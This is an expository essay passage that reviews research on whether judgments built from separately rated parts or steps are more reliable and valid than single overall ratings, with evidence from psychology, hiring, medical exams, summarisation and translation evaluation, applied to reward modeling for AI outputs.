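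Seeing the alternatives side by side can remove some of these errors. In another of Hsee's experiments, students would pay an average of $2.26 for 7 ounces of ice cream heaped in a 5-ounce cup, while other students would pay $1.66 for 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup. Students who saw both cups offered $1.56 for the smaller serving and $1.85 for the larger. Hsee's explanation is that people who judge one thing alone rely on whatever is easy to judge, and anyone can see that a cup isn't full, while few people know whether 8 ounces is a lot. Averaging doesn't explain this result, because there are no separate parts to average.

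A rater who scores one answer from 1 to 7 has nothing to compare it with, like the students who saw a single cup. A rater who chooses between two answers can see that one covers more. But seeing them side by side doesn't help with a quality that is hard to judge in either answer, such as whether an unfamiliar claim is true.

### Inconsistent weights

People also change how much weight they give the same information from one case to the next. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg measured how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. Twenty-nine clinicians had used 11 personality-test scores per patient to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that clinician's judgments, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. On average, these weighted sums still matched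 the diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, with a correlation of 0.31 against 0.28.

The formula does better than the clinician because it applies the clinician's own weights the same way every time. Suppose the formula's scores correlate at 0.5 with the truth and at 0.8 with the clinician's verdicts, and the rest of the variation in the verdicts is noise. The verdicts then correlate with the truth at only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

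Dawes collected more comparisons of this kind in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one, students predicted the grades of psychology graduate students from ten pieces of information about each. Their predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.33, while formulas built to imitate the students reached 0.50. A formula that weighted all ten pieces equally reached 0.60, so the students had chosen poor weights as well as applying them inconsistently. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information matters but bad at combining it.

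This is good evidence for letting a formula combine the parts, but those formulas used information such as test scores. In a step-level scheme, the formula's inputs are the rater's own scores, which contain errors. A reward model trained on holistic judgments also provides some of the benefit of Goldberg's formulas. It fits a single scoring function to thousands of judgments, which averages out much of the raters' inconsistency but not any bias they share.

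### The halo effect

Thorndike described the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). When army officers rated aviation cadets, their ratings of physique correlated with their ratings of intelligence (0.31), leadership (0.39) and character (0.28). Thorndike thought that correlations like these were too high and too similar to reflect the cadets' actual qualities, and concluded that the officers' general impression of each cadet had influenced every rating. But he had no independent measure of these qualities, and some of them may really go together.

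In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson filmed the same teacher in two interviews, one in which he was warm and one in which he was cold. His face and foreign accent were the same in both. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Some who saw the cold interview thought instead that his accent and manner had made them dislike him.

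The halo effect in this experiment distorted ratings of separate parts, so breaking a judgment into pieces does not remove the effect if the same person rates every piece. Telling raters to guard against it may not help much either, since the students did not notice it in themselves.

A halo effect is hard to detect once ratings have been collected, as a survey by Li and colleagues shows. They asked 324 hospital outpatients to rate several parts of their visit in one sitting. Ratings of the visit's course, high point and end correlated with trust in the doctor at 0.84, 0.83 and 0.86. A strong halo effect would produce correlations this high and this similar, but so would a doctor who was equally good throughout. Li and colleagues warn that ratings collected in a single sitting are open to halo effects.

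### The same errors in ratings of AI output

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found a halo effect in judgments of AI output in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). They instructed language models to answer more or less assertively and had crowdworkers mark the errors in the answers. Compared with expert annotators, the crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded confident. The crowdworkers were looking for one specific kind of error, so a confident tone can distort part-level ratings as well as overall scores. The overall scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

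Even two kinds of holistic judgment can disagree. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 crowdworkers score individual answers from 1 to 7 and another 13 choose between pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. They turned the scores into preferences, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4. Across 500 pairs, the two methods produced the same preference only 40.6% of the time.

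Most of the mismatches are mild. In 45.0% of cases one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and the two methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2%. Different people also did the two tasks, and people disagree even on the same task. On the choice task alone, Bansal and colleagues found that one worker agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the two methods agree 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1% of the time. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that ordinary disagreement between people could account for most of the gap.

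Another result from the same study is better evidence that the method of asking matters. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and one on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the picked answers by choosing between pairs, the model trained on choices raised the share of wins by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. That advantage disappeared when people scored answers one at a time, with gains of 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on scores.

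Length and style also sway overall verdicts, though not in every dataset. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. *Does Style Matter?* (2024), by the site's developers, added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model and found that length had by far the largest effect on the votes. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that people voting on chatbots that search the web preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims. Bansal and colleagues found no preference for longer answers, but they had capped the answers at 128 tokens, which left little room for such a preference.

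In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that length, heavy formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness correlated, on average, slightly negatively with human preference labels (−0.12) but positively with the labels of a strong reward model (0.36). A reward model may therefore favour long answers even if the people who trained it do not.

People ignore the length of a medical procedure but reward the length of an answer, perhaps because an answer's length is visible at a glance. Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000) agree in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* that duration counts when something draws attention to it. Hsee's explanation for the ice cream also fits, because length, citations and a confident tone are easy to judge, while accuracy is hard.

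### When the verdict should differ from the sum

These experiments show that overall judgments are not sums, which does not by itself make them wrong. For pain, though, there is a good argument that they are wrong. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) treat it almost as a principle of logic that adding moments of misery should make an experience worse. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake for this reason. They doubt that the students would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water if someone had offered them a dry towel after 60 seconds. One student who had compared the two durations muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

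The end of an answer, unlike the end of a cold-water trial, can change the value of everything before it. Suppose a chatbot explains a medicine correctly in nine lines and gives a dangerous dose in the tenth. At one point per correct line, the answer scores 9 out of 10. A rater who goes by the worst line and the last line rightly gives it a very low score, because the reader will act on the dose. Averaging can also be right. The lists of reasons to quit smoking were meant to persuade, so if weak reasons made readers less persuaded, the longer lists really were worse.

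Even for pain, the right standard depends on the question. Ariely, Loewenstein and Kahneman disagree about much, but they agree that someone who is asked how painful a colonoscopy was can properly answer by describing its worst moment. Ariely and Loewenstein argue that neglecting duration leads to bad decisions only when people don't know how long the next episode will last, can't control its length, and could have predicted that length from the last episode, a combination they think is rare. Kahneman thinks that people often choose based on a remembered impression that leaves out duration, and that this sometimes leads them to choices they would not want.

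Researchers can separate errors from good judgment by changing something that shouldn't matter. An answer that lists five unrelated facts about a city is worth the same in any order, so raters are making an error if they score it lower when the weakest fact comes last. The test wouldn't work for a mathematical solution, where order matters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo used a similar approach when they varied how assertive an answer sounded and compared the errors raters marked with those experts marked.

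Another approach is to compare both scores with an independent measure of quality, such as whether people who followed the advice got the result they wanted. Let S be the summed score, H the holistic score and Q the independent measure, all on the same scale, and find the value of c that best fits

Q = S + c × (H − S)

When overall verdicts differ from the sum of the step ratings, a c close to 0 means the verdicts are wrong, and a c close to 1 means they are right and the sum leaves something out.

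Noise can make c misleading. In the earlier ten-step example with one rater and no halo, the squared error was 10 for the sum and 16 for the holistic score. If different people gave the two scores, c would be 10/(10 + 16) = 0.38, even though the true value in that example is exactly the sum. The holistic score helps there only as a second measurement that corrects some of the noise in the sum. The study therefore needs to average over enough raters that the remaining gaps between H and S are systematic. The independent measure, Q, must also be free of the raters' biases. If it comes from experts who like long answers as much as the raters do, their shared taste will push c towards 1.

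## Experiments comparing separate ratings with one overall rating

Researchers in personnel selection, medical training and education have often had people judge the same things in two ways, by rating the parts separately and by giving one overall rating. Most of these experiments measured how closely the raters agreed. Fewer compared the ratings with an independent measure of quality, and a method that produces close agreement sometimes matches that measure poorly.

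### Agreement between raters

The US National Institutes of Health once refused to have reviewers rate grant proposals criterion by criterion, because nobody had tested the method on scientific material. In *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) tested it at scientific conventions. Some participants gave each talk one overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria. The five-criterion ratings had higher inter-rater reliability in four of the six sessions. The difference was statistically significant in three of those four, and also across all six sessions combined. In a second experiment, with posters, the separate ratings again had higher reliability, but the difference was not significant.

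Part of the gain probably comes from averaging, since some of a person's errors cancel across five ratings. The rest may come from the rating form. If one listener cares mostly about clear slides and another about the statistics, their overall ratings of a talk will differ, but they may answer similarly when the form asks about each separately. Their totals then agree because the form gives everyone the same definition of a good talk, which may not be the right one.

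The gain may also not be worth the extra time. If one person's overall rating has a reliability of 0.5 and one person's five-criterion score has a reliability of 0.6, the average of two people's overall ratings would have a reliability of 0.67.

Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, compared both kinds of rating with people's choices between pairs, the format that most reward models learn from. In two of their experiments, participants rated colleges overall, rated each of four characteristics separately, and chose between pairs of colleges. Rankings built from the separate ratings matched the choices better than the overall ratings did, although in the second experiment this was true for a set of 10 colleges but not for a set of 60. People who rate 60 colleges may settle into a steady way of weighing the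 characteristics, which would leave less inconsistency for separate ratings to remove. Raters on a reward modeling project judge far more than 60 outputs, so the result for the larger set is probably more relevant to them. Because the participants made the choices themselves, a match shows that their judgments were consistent but doesn't show that they were right about the colleges.

Participants in all three 2010 experiments preferred to give overall ratings. Arkes and colleagues suspected that an overall rating makes it easier to use appealing but illegitimate criteria, such as a job applicant's looks. In the third experiment, which used job applicants, separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics. This fits their suspicion, but people may also prefer overall ratings simply because they take less work.

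Cornelius and Lyness (1980), in *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses*, asked 115 people to rate the demands of their own jobs on 13 scales, on two occasions several weeks apart. Some rated the job as a whole, while others rated every task in it and an algorithm combined their ratings. The combined scores agreed better between people than the overall ratings did, but the overall ratings were just as consistent over time and matched the ratings of supervisors and professional job analysts just as well. If the algorithm had only removed noise, its scores should also have been closer to the supervisors' ratings. The workers may instead have come to agree on something that the supervisors didn't see, or the scores may have been closer by too little to detect.

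Medical educators have studied the question most. In a typical skills examination, trainees move between stations and perform a task at each, such as closing a wound on a model. An examiner either ticks off actions on a checklist or gives global ratings of how well the trainee did. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covered 45 studies that used both methods, with 1,819 trainees in all. Inter-rater reliability was similar for checklists (0.81) and global ratings (0.78). Trainees' scores were more consistent from station to station with global ratings (0.80) than with checklists (0.69). Ilgen and colleagues suspect this is partly because every station needs its own checklist, while the same global scale can be used at all of them.

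The typical global scale in these studies had seven items, such as the handling of instruments and the flow of the procedure, and the typical checklist had 17 items, each marked yes or no. Most of the studies therefore compared many yes-or-no judgments of actions with a few graded judgments of broader qualities, not with a single overall verdict. In 39 of the 45 studies, the same rater completed both forms, so an impression formed while filling in one could affect the other.

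Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, avoided both problems. Examiners scored 39 medical students with detailed checklists at eight stations, and another 57 at the same stations with one global rating per station. Reliability between raters and between stations was the same for both methods.

Checklists were much less reliable than a single overall rating in a Dutch emergency care course. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014), eight raters scored videos of 22 doctors in training. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.30 on whether the doctors made the right decisions, 0.39 on whether they made them in time, and 0.50 on overall performance. To reach a reliability of 0.80, the course would need 13 raters to judge whether decisions were correct, but only four to judge overall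 performance. The raters came from different specialties and disagreed about which checklist items were relevant.

Easy cases may also have lowered the checklist's reliability. The videos showed two emergencies in which the course's trainees had averaged 92% and 96% on the checklist. When most trainees do nearly every step correctly, reliability falls even if raters make few mistakes. Step labels on the output of a strong model would have the same problem.

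The yes-or-no format probably explains some of the checklists' weakness. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, raters scored 45 physicians on ultrasound scans of the heart, using a checklist with a five-point scale for each item. The checklist was more reliable than the global rating, and both separated experienced physicians from less experienced ones.

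### Accuracy against an outside measure

The best evidence that formulas improve accuracy comes from hiring and university admissions, where researchers can later measure how people perform. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies in which experts and a formula predicted the same outcomes from the same kinds of information, such as test scores, interviews and work simulations. The experts had all the information the formula used, and sometimes more. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes.

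| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Researchers had fitted the weights in many of the formulas to known outcomes, which gave those formulas an advantage over a simple sum of ratings. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for the resulting overfitting, and under the strictest correction the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes. But eight of the comparisons in their data used only equal weights, which need no fitting. The formula did better in all eight, by 0.07 to 0.17. The experts did better in a sample of 38 students, where faculty ratings correlated with later results at 0.74 and the formula at 0.54.

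A broader review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found a smaller advantage for formulas. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts at predicting human health and behaviour. They substantially outperformed the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Experts might still notice combinations that a sum misses, such as a candidate whose weak test scores matter less because of an unusual career. But Kuncel and colleagues cite research finding that the part of an expert's judgment that a weighted sum can't reproduce usually predicts little or nothing by itself. This is evidence against assuming that experts are right whenever they depart from the sum, at least when the parts are test scores and interview results.

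Surgical examinations produced the opposite result. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgeons in training on eight simulated operations, with two qualified surgeons marking each one. One surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave global ratings, while the other gave only global ratings. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in participants' years of training. Adding the same examiners' global ratings raised this to 71%, so the global ratings contained useful information that the checklists had missed. Results were very similar when the researchers used independent evaluations of how the operations had turned out.

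The two results are compatible because the formula had as much information as the experts in hiring, but less than the examiner in surgery. The hiring experts saw the same test scores as the formula, so they could do better only by combining them more skilfully. The surgical checklist recorded whether the surgeon placed a stitch, while the examiner could also see whether the hand was steady and the stitch neat. A formula can't recover details that the part ratings leave out. Similarly, a sum of right-or-wrong labels for the steps of an answer leaves out anything else the rater noticed about how good each step was.

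Other medical studies found smaller differences. Cunnington and colleagues found that checklists and single overall ratings correlated about equally with a multiple-choice test. Dankbaar and colleagues found that the overall rating had a correlation of 0.27 with a knowledge test, compared with 0.14 for the checklist, but with about 140 doctors this gap could easily be due to chance. In most of the studies that Ilgen and colleagues reviewed, the two methods correlated about equally with outside measures such as years of training. The overall rating usually had the stronger correlation in the studies where they differed.

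### High totals despite serious mistakes

The closest medical equivalent to a solution with steps is a procedure with a fixed sequence of actions. For *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists*, Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues (2011) filmed 34 first-year residents inserting a central venous catheter (a tube that goes into a large vein) on a simulator. Two trained evaluators scored each video with a 10-item checklist, a 21-item checklist and a set of global ratings.

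The two evaluators agreed more closely on checklist totals than on overall ability. Their totals correlated at 0.88 for the short list and 0.89 for the long one, while their agreement on overall ability was 0.63. But the evaluators judged 13 residents not competent to do the procedure alone, and 11 of those 13 had scored at least 80% on both checklists. Five of the 11 had broken sterility, four had let go of the guidewire (which can slip into the patient's vein), and two had tried more than six times to get into the vein.

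The long checklist had an item for never letting go of the wire and another for keeping everything sterile. A resident who failed only one of these would still score 20 out of 21, or 95%, because the total weights every item equally. Rating each step more accurately would not fix this, because the problem comes from adding the ratings together. Neither checklist had an item for the number of attempts, so a resident could make too many without lowering the score.

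A higher pass mark does not solve the problem. At 90%, either checklist would have failed seven of the 13 residents judged not competent, but also four or five of the 21 judged competent. Ma and colleagues took the evaluators' own overall ratings as the standard of competence, which gives global ratings an unfair advantage. Mistakes such as a dropped wire are harder to dispute because they are visible on the video.

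Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, makes a similar case about university essays and other open-ended work. When a teacher adds up scores on a fixed list of criteria, an essay that barely addresses the question still earns points for its style and presentation. An essay may also be excellent for a reason that isn't on the list. Sadler once collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, while a typical marking scheme uses 6 to 12. A sum also ignores interactions between criteria, and even six criteria form 15 pairs.

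Sadler also proposes a way to test whether a list of criteria is complete. Assessors should look for a work that is clearly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, and one that is strong on every criterion but clearly isn't good. If they find either, the list is incomplete or its scores shouldn't be added up. A reward modeling project could run this test cheaply before paying for thousands of ratings, by looking for answers whose summed scores differ widely from their overall ratings.

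Sadler also observes that teachers often form an overall view first, and that some adjust the criterion scores if they add up to a different grade. This challenges the whole comparison between methods, because part-level ratings made this way are derived from a holistic judgment. Averaging them loses the benefit of independent errors. A researcher could also be falsely reassured by how closely the sums match the overall scores.

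Sadler based these observations on conversations with academics and did not measure how often the problems occur. He also concedes that fatigue, drifting standards and the influence of the previous essay affect holistic grading, and he sees little reason to think that judgments of single criteria avoid these problems. His argument assumes that a skilled teacher who disagrees with the total is usually right. The hiring studies found that experts who departed from a formula were usually wrong, but those experts were predicting something that researchers could later measure. Researchers have no such measure for the quality of an essay or of many chatbot answers.

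### Rating the parts first and judging the whole last

In *Noise* (2021), a book about inconsistency in human judgment, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein propose a compromise called the mediating assessments protocol. A group facing a decision, such as whether to buy a company, first lists the separate questions that matter. It then assesses each one on the facts, as independently as possible and preferably using different people. The members make an overall judgment only after all the assessments are finished, with the separate scores in front of them. They may then use intuition, but the delay is meant to stop an early impression from influencing the assessments.

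The idea goes back to Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in the 1950s, which he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Interviewers had been giving recruits a general evaluation that barely predicted later performance. Kahneman had them ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving on to the next. When the interviewers objected to working so mechanically, he also let them close their eyes at the end, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted commanders' later evaluations much better than the old interviews had, and the final intuitive score did as well as the sum.

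This supports collecting separate ratings before an overall verdict. But the new interviews also used different questions from the old ones, so delaying the verdict may not be the only cause of the improvement. The final intuitive verdict also did no better than the sum of the six trait ratings. Combining the two could still help if their errors differed, and Kahneman's formula weighted them equally.

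Other experiments are less encouraging. Cornelius and Lyness had a third group of workers rate every task in their job and then give their own overall ratings. This group did worst on every measure, including agreement between workers, consistency over time and agreement with supervisors. In his summary of the study, Wesley Gray reports a correlation between the two occasions of 0.60 for this group, compared with 0.80 for simple overall ratings and 0.82 for the algorithm. Rating every task on 13 scales is tedious, so the workers may have been tired by the time they gave their overall ratings, and they may also have had too many scores to keep in mind.

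In the surgical examinations, Regehr and colleagues found that examiners who had just completed a checklist gave global ratings about as reliable and valid as those of examiners who had not. Perhaps the checklist did no harm because qualified surgeons watching a 15-minute operation had less trouble forming an overall view than workers who had just rated dozens of separate tasks.

Some of the hiring studies also resemble the protocol. At an assessment centre, candidates do several exercises, and assessors score each one before discussing an overall rating. In a 1988 study by Feltham, which Kuncel and colleagues include in their data, an equally weighted total of the exercise scores correlated with job performance at 0.28, compared with 0.16 for the assessors' group judgment. The group judgment was less accurate than the total even though the assessors had the separate scores when they made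 it.

Scoring the parts first may also raise the overall score. In *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores* (Singer and LeMahieu, 2011), trained teachers scored 257 middle school essays on a six-point scale. Teachers who gave only an overall score averaged 2.79, and those who gave an overall score before rating six traits averaged 2.77. Those who rated the traits first gave an average overall score of 3.00. Singer and LeMahieu suggest that raters who score an essay trait by trait repeatedly look for evidence of achievement and give the writer the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases.

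The study's own data suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the teachers who scored the traits first and the whole essay second may just have been lenient. There were only six of them, and they also gave higher trait scores than a separate group who rated only the traits. The gap was between 0.31 and 0.44 points on five of the six traits, although both groups began with the same task. The statistical analysis could not rule out leniency because it treated each essay as a separate data point.

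An extra 0.2 points on every essay would cancel out in comparisons, but a project that mixed the two rating orders would give some outputs an undeserved advantage. It is more worrying that some overall scores received little thought. When one teacher who had rated the traits first described her thinking aloud, the transcript had two pages on the traits and one sentence on the overall score. The main reason to ask for an overall score is to catch problems that the trait ratings missed, and a score given with so little thought is unlikely to do that.

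The protocol's independence requirement may therefore matter more than its order. In the essay study and the job study, the person who gave the overall verdict had also rated all the parts. A labelling project could instead give the finished step ratings to someone new, who would read the whole output and look for omissions and contradictions. This would require another full reading, and the hiring results suggest limiting that person's power to overrule the total, for instance to cases where they can name a specific mistake.

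### From criteria to steps

Most of these experiments asked people to rate criteria, such as the clarity of a talk, which usually apply to the whole work, whereas a step is only one part of it. Someone who rates clarity has to consider the entire talk, so the rater does much of the combining mentally even when criteria are rated separately. Step ratings leave more of the combining to the formula. Averaging independent errors should also help with step ratings, but the hiring results are a weaker guide here because a candidate's test score and interview rating come from different sources and have largely unrelated errors. One rater usually labels all the steps of a solution and may misunderstand the problem throughout.

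These experiments also fixed the number of parts. Every talk received five ratings, and every resident inserting a catheter was scored on the same two checklists, so the experiments could not show the advantage that a sum gives to longer outputs. A high total can hide a serious mistake in step-level ratings too, and this danger grows with length. A fatal error lowers the total by one point out of 21 on the longer catheter checklist, but by only one out of 60 in a 60-step solution scored the same way.

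A medical checklist also specifies in advance what the trainee should do, so a trainee who forgets an action loses a point. Step ratings don't capture such omissions, but for routine tasks a project team could write out the required steps beforehand and score each output against them. This is much harder for open-ended requests or mathematical problems with several valid solutions.

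## Marking errors in a text versus scoring the whole text

Several research groups have had people rate the same machine-written texts both in parts and as wholes. They mainly wanted to compare systems that summarise, translate or chat, but a reward model could learn from the same kinds of ratings. Each part is a separate stretch of text, such as a clause, a phrase or a turn in a conversation, so the parts are more like steps than the criteria in most of the hiring and medical studies were.

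### Rating summaries clause by clause

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied ratings of faithfulness, meaning whether the source document supports what a summary says. They surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more, and only 44 had people evaluate the summaries. Raters judged whole summaries in 37 of the 44 and smaller pieces in 6. Only 12 papers reported inter-rater agreement.

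The team then tried both methods on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, some written by language models and some by people. For the part-level ratings, the researchers cut sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, which usually produced clauses. Three raters marked each clause as supported by the source or not, and each rater's score for the summary was the percentage of clauses they marked as supported. For the holistic ratings, three people each gave the summary a single score, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. The table shows how much raters differed on the same summary, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

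| Summaries | Whole-summary scores | Averaged clause ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with copying from the source limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. This agreement is weak support for either method, because each ranking covered only two language models and the human writers. If the human summaries were certain to rank first, two methods that ordered the models at random would match on both datasets a quarter of the time.

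### Why a smaller spread can mislead

The smaller standard deviation doesn't by itself show higher agreement, though Krishna and colleagues treat it that way. Suppose someone moved each whole-summary score for the stories towards 50, so that a 90 became 65 and a 30 became 43. The spread between raters would fall from 18.5 to 6.8, the same drop as in the table, but nobody would have rated more accurately. The differences between good and bad summaries would have shrunk by the same factor.

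Averaging clause ratings can compress scores in a similar way. A rater who thinks two false clauses ruin a 20-clause summary may give it 30 out of 100, while its clause score is 90. If nearly all summaries of this length have at most five false clauses, their true clause scores lie between 75 and 100, which makes real differences between them harder to detect.

Reliability takes this into account. Assume that the true whole-summary scores vary between summaries with a standard deviation of 20. The reliability of one rater's scores is then 20² / (20² + 18.5²) = 0.54. The reliability of the clause scores depends on how much their own true values vary:

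| Standard deviation of true clause scores | Noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.8 | 0.35 |
| 7.4 | 6.8 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 0.76 |

With the same noise of 6.8 points, the clause scores could be less, equally or more reliable than the whole-summary scores. Raters also don't have to be careful to produce a spread of 6.8 points. If each rater independently mislabels one clause in ten, averaging over 20 clauses leaves a typical error of 6.7 points.

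Compression can't explain another result, however. Krishna and colleagues calculated the correlation between the human scores and those of automatic metrics (programs that score summaries). They repeated the calculation many times with raters drawn at random for each summary, to see how much it depended on the raters. On the biomedical summaries, the uncertainty in the correlation averaged 0.15 with clause ratings and 0.35 with whole-summary scores. Moving every score towards 50 leaves a correlation unchanged, so a narrower range alone would not have reduced the uncertainty. This is good evidence that the clause scores contained less noise relative to the differences between summaries. The confidence intervals for each system's average score were also narrower, but those are measured in points, so compression would have narrowed them anyway.

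The clause method may not be what narrowed the intervals, because on both datasets the clause ratings and the whole-summary scores came from different people. For the stories, the whole-summary scores came from an earlier project, and the clauses were rated by six freelancers who had passed a test of spotting planted errors. For the biomedical summaries, three of those six rated the clauses, and three new raters, two of them with doctorates in biomedical fields, scored the whole summaries. The choice of raters can matter a great deal. In an early trial of that test, crowdworkers were right 62% of the time, compared with about 90% for freelancers with writing experience.

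Rating clauses is slow, but raters speed up after the first few. In a separate experiment on planted errors, raters took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five and 41 seconds per clause overall. The first clauses took longer because raters had to get to know a source of several thousand words. A project could also save time by having people rate a random half of the clauses. In the study's data, scores from half the clauses ranked the summaries much as the full scores did (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%.

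### Checking summaries against a list of facts

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) avoided both weaknesses of the clause experiment. They drew their raters from a single pool of crowdworkers and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Compressing the scores reduces both disagreements by the same proportion, so alpha doesn't change.

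The researchers broke human-written reference summaries of news articles into short facts, which they called atomic content units. Crowdworkers then checked whether each fact appeared in a machine-written summary. A summary that included seven of a reference's ten facts scored 70%. For comparison, workers also scored whole summaries from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.76 for the fact-based scores, 0.27 for whole-summary ratings of similarity to the reference, and 0.22 for ratings of how well the summary covered the article.

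Part of this large gap arises because the researchers had already listed the facts that mattered, so the raters only had to look for them. Two researchers might have written different lists, and the alpha of 0.76 doesn't measure that disagreement. Someone rating the steps of a new solution has no such list and must decide what counts as a mistake.

The whole-summary ratings also had a validity problem. Some workers scored the summaries without seeing the articles. Across 12 systems, their average scores correlated at 0.93 with those of workers who had the articles, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with summary length. Workers asked to judge coverage seem to have mostly rewarded summaries they would have liked without reading the articles, especially long ones.

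The fact-based scores are not clearly more valid than the overall ratings. In a comparison of four systems, workers who had the articles rated GPT-3 highest, at 3.76 out of 5, but its summaries contained 27% of the reference facts, the lowest share of the four. The same workers gave the human-written references 2.94, lower than any of the systems. A list of facts taken from a summary that readers dislike may be a poor guide to what they need, even though raters can check it consistently.

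Counting facts also favours longer summaries. One system's summaries averaged 78 words and included 44.5% of the facts, while another's averaged 56 words and included 36.4%. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for exceeding the length of the reference, strong enough that scores no longer correlated with length. The two systems then scored 34.9 and 34.1. The penalty removes the unfair advantage of longer summaries, but it would also remove a fair one if they were more useful.

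### Three ways to score a translation

Researchers have compared the methods most thoroughly in machine translation. The annual Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, has people evaluate competing systems. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), a paper on automatic scoring, the WMT data from 2015 to 2024 contain three kinds of human rating:

- In Direct Assessment (DA), a rater gives a segment, which is a sentence or paragraph, one score from 0 to 100.
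- In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a rater marks every error, picks a category for it and calls it major or minor. A formula then adds up the penalties.
- In Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT introduced in 2024, a rater marks major and minor errors without categories and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100.

A major error seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read. Minor errors include awkward style and small slips of grammar. The usual MQM formula is

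score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

so a segment with one major and two minor errors scores −7.

The early evidence favoured MQM. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in the output of top systems from the 2020 campaign, in two language pairs. Their ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowdworkers' ratings, and it placed human translations clearly above machine ones. If the human translations were better, the professionals' scores were more valid. But the crowdworkers had given overall ratings instead of marking errors, so either the change of raters or the change of method could explain the result.

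### Overall scores and summed marks from the same raters

ESA allows a cleaner comparison because each rater gives both an overall score and a set of marks that a formula can add up. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested ESA on English-to-German translations produced by 12 systems and a human translator for the 2023 campaign. Eight bilingual speakers rated the translations with ESA, and ten translators later did the same. Ten experienced MQM raters marked the same texts with MQM. The researchers used the official 2023 MQM ratings, which they considered very high in quality, as the standard of comparison.

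The new MQM raters marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the official raters marked 3.37 on the same translations. The average summed score was therefore −1.2 from the new raters and −7.1 from the official ones. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups of raters. The two campaigns still agreed on which system was better in about 74 of the 78 pairs. If one group counts more things as errors, this has little effect on how the systems compare, as long as that group rates every system.

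The formula also penalises length, because it adds up errors. A segment with two major errors scores −10. If the source text and its translation are both repeated, the segment has four major errors and scores −20, although the translation is no worse. Kocmi and colleagues consider this especially troublesome when the segments are paragraphs of different lengths. Summing penalties therefore favours short outputs, whereas long ones benefit when points for correct steps are summed. An overall score from 0 to 100 has no built-in penalty for length.

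The overall scores ranked the systems more accurately than the sums of the same raters' marks. They also agreed better with the official ratings of single segments. The rank correlation was 0.227 for the overall score and 0.170 for the sum in the first group of ESA raters, and 0.250 and 0.236 in the second. The official ratings were themselves sums of error marks, which should have favoured the summed scores, so this is fairly strong evidence for the overall score.

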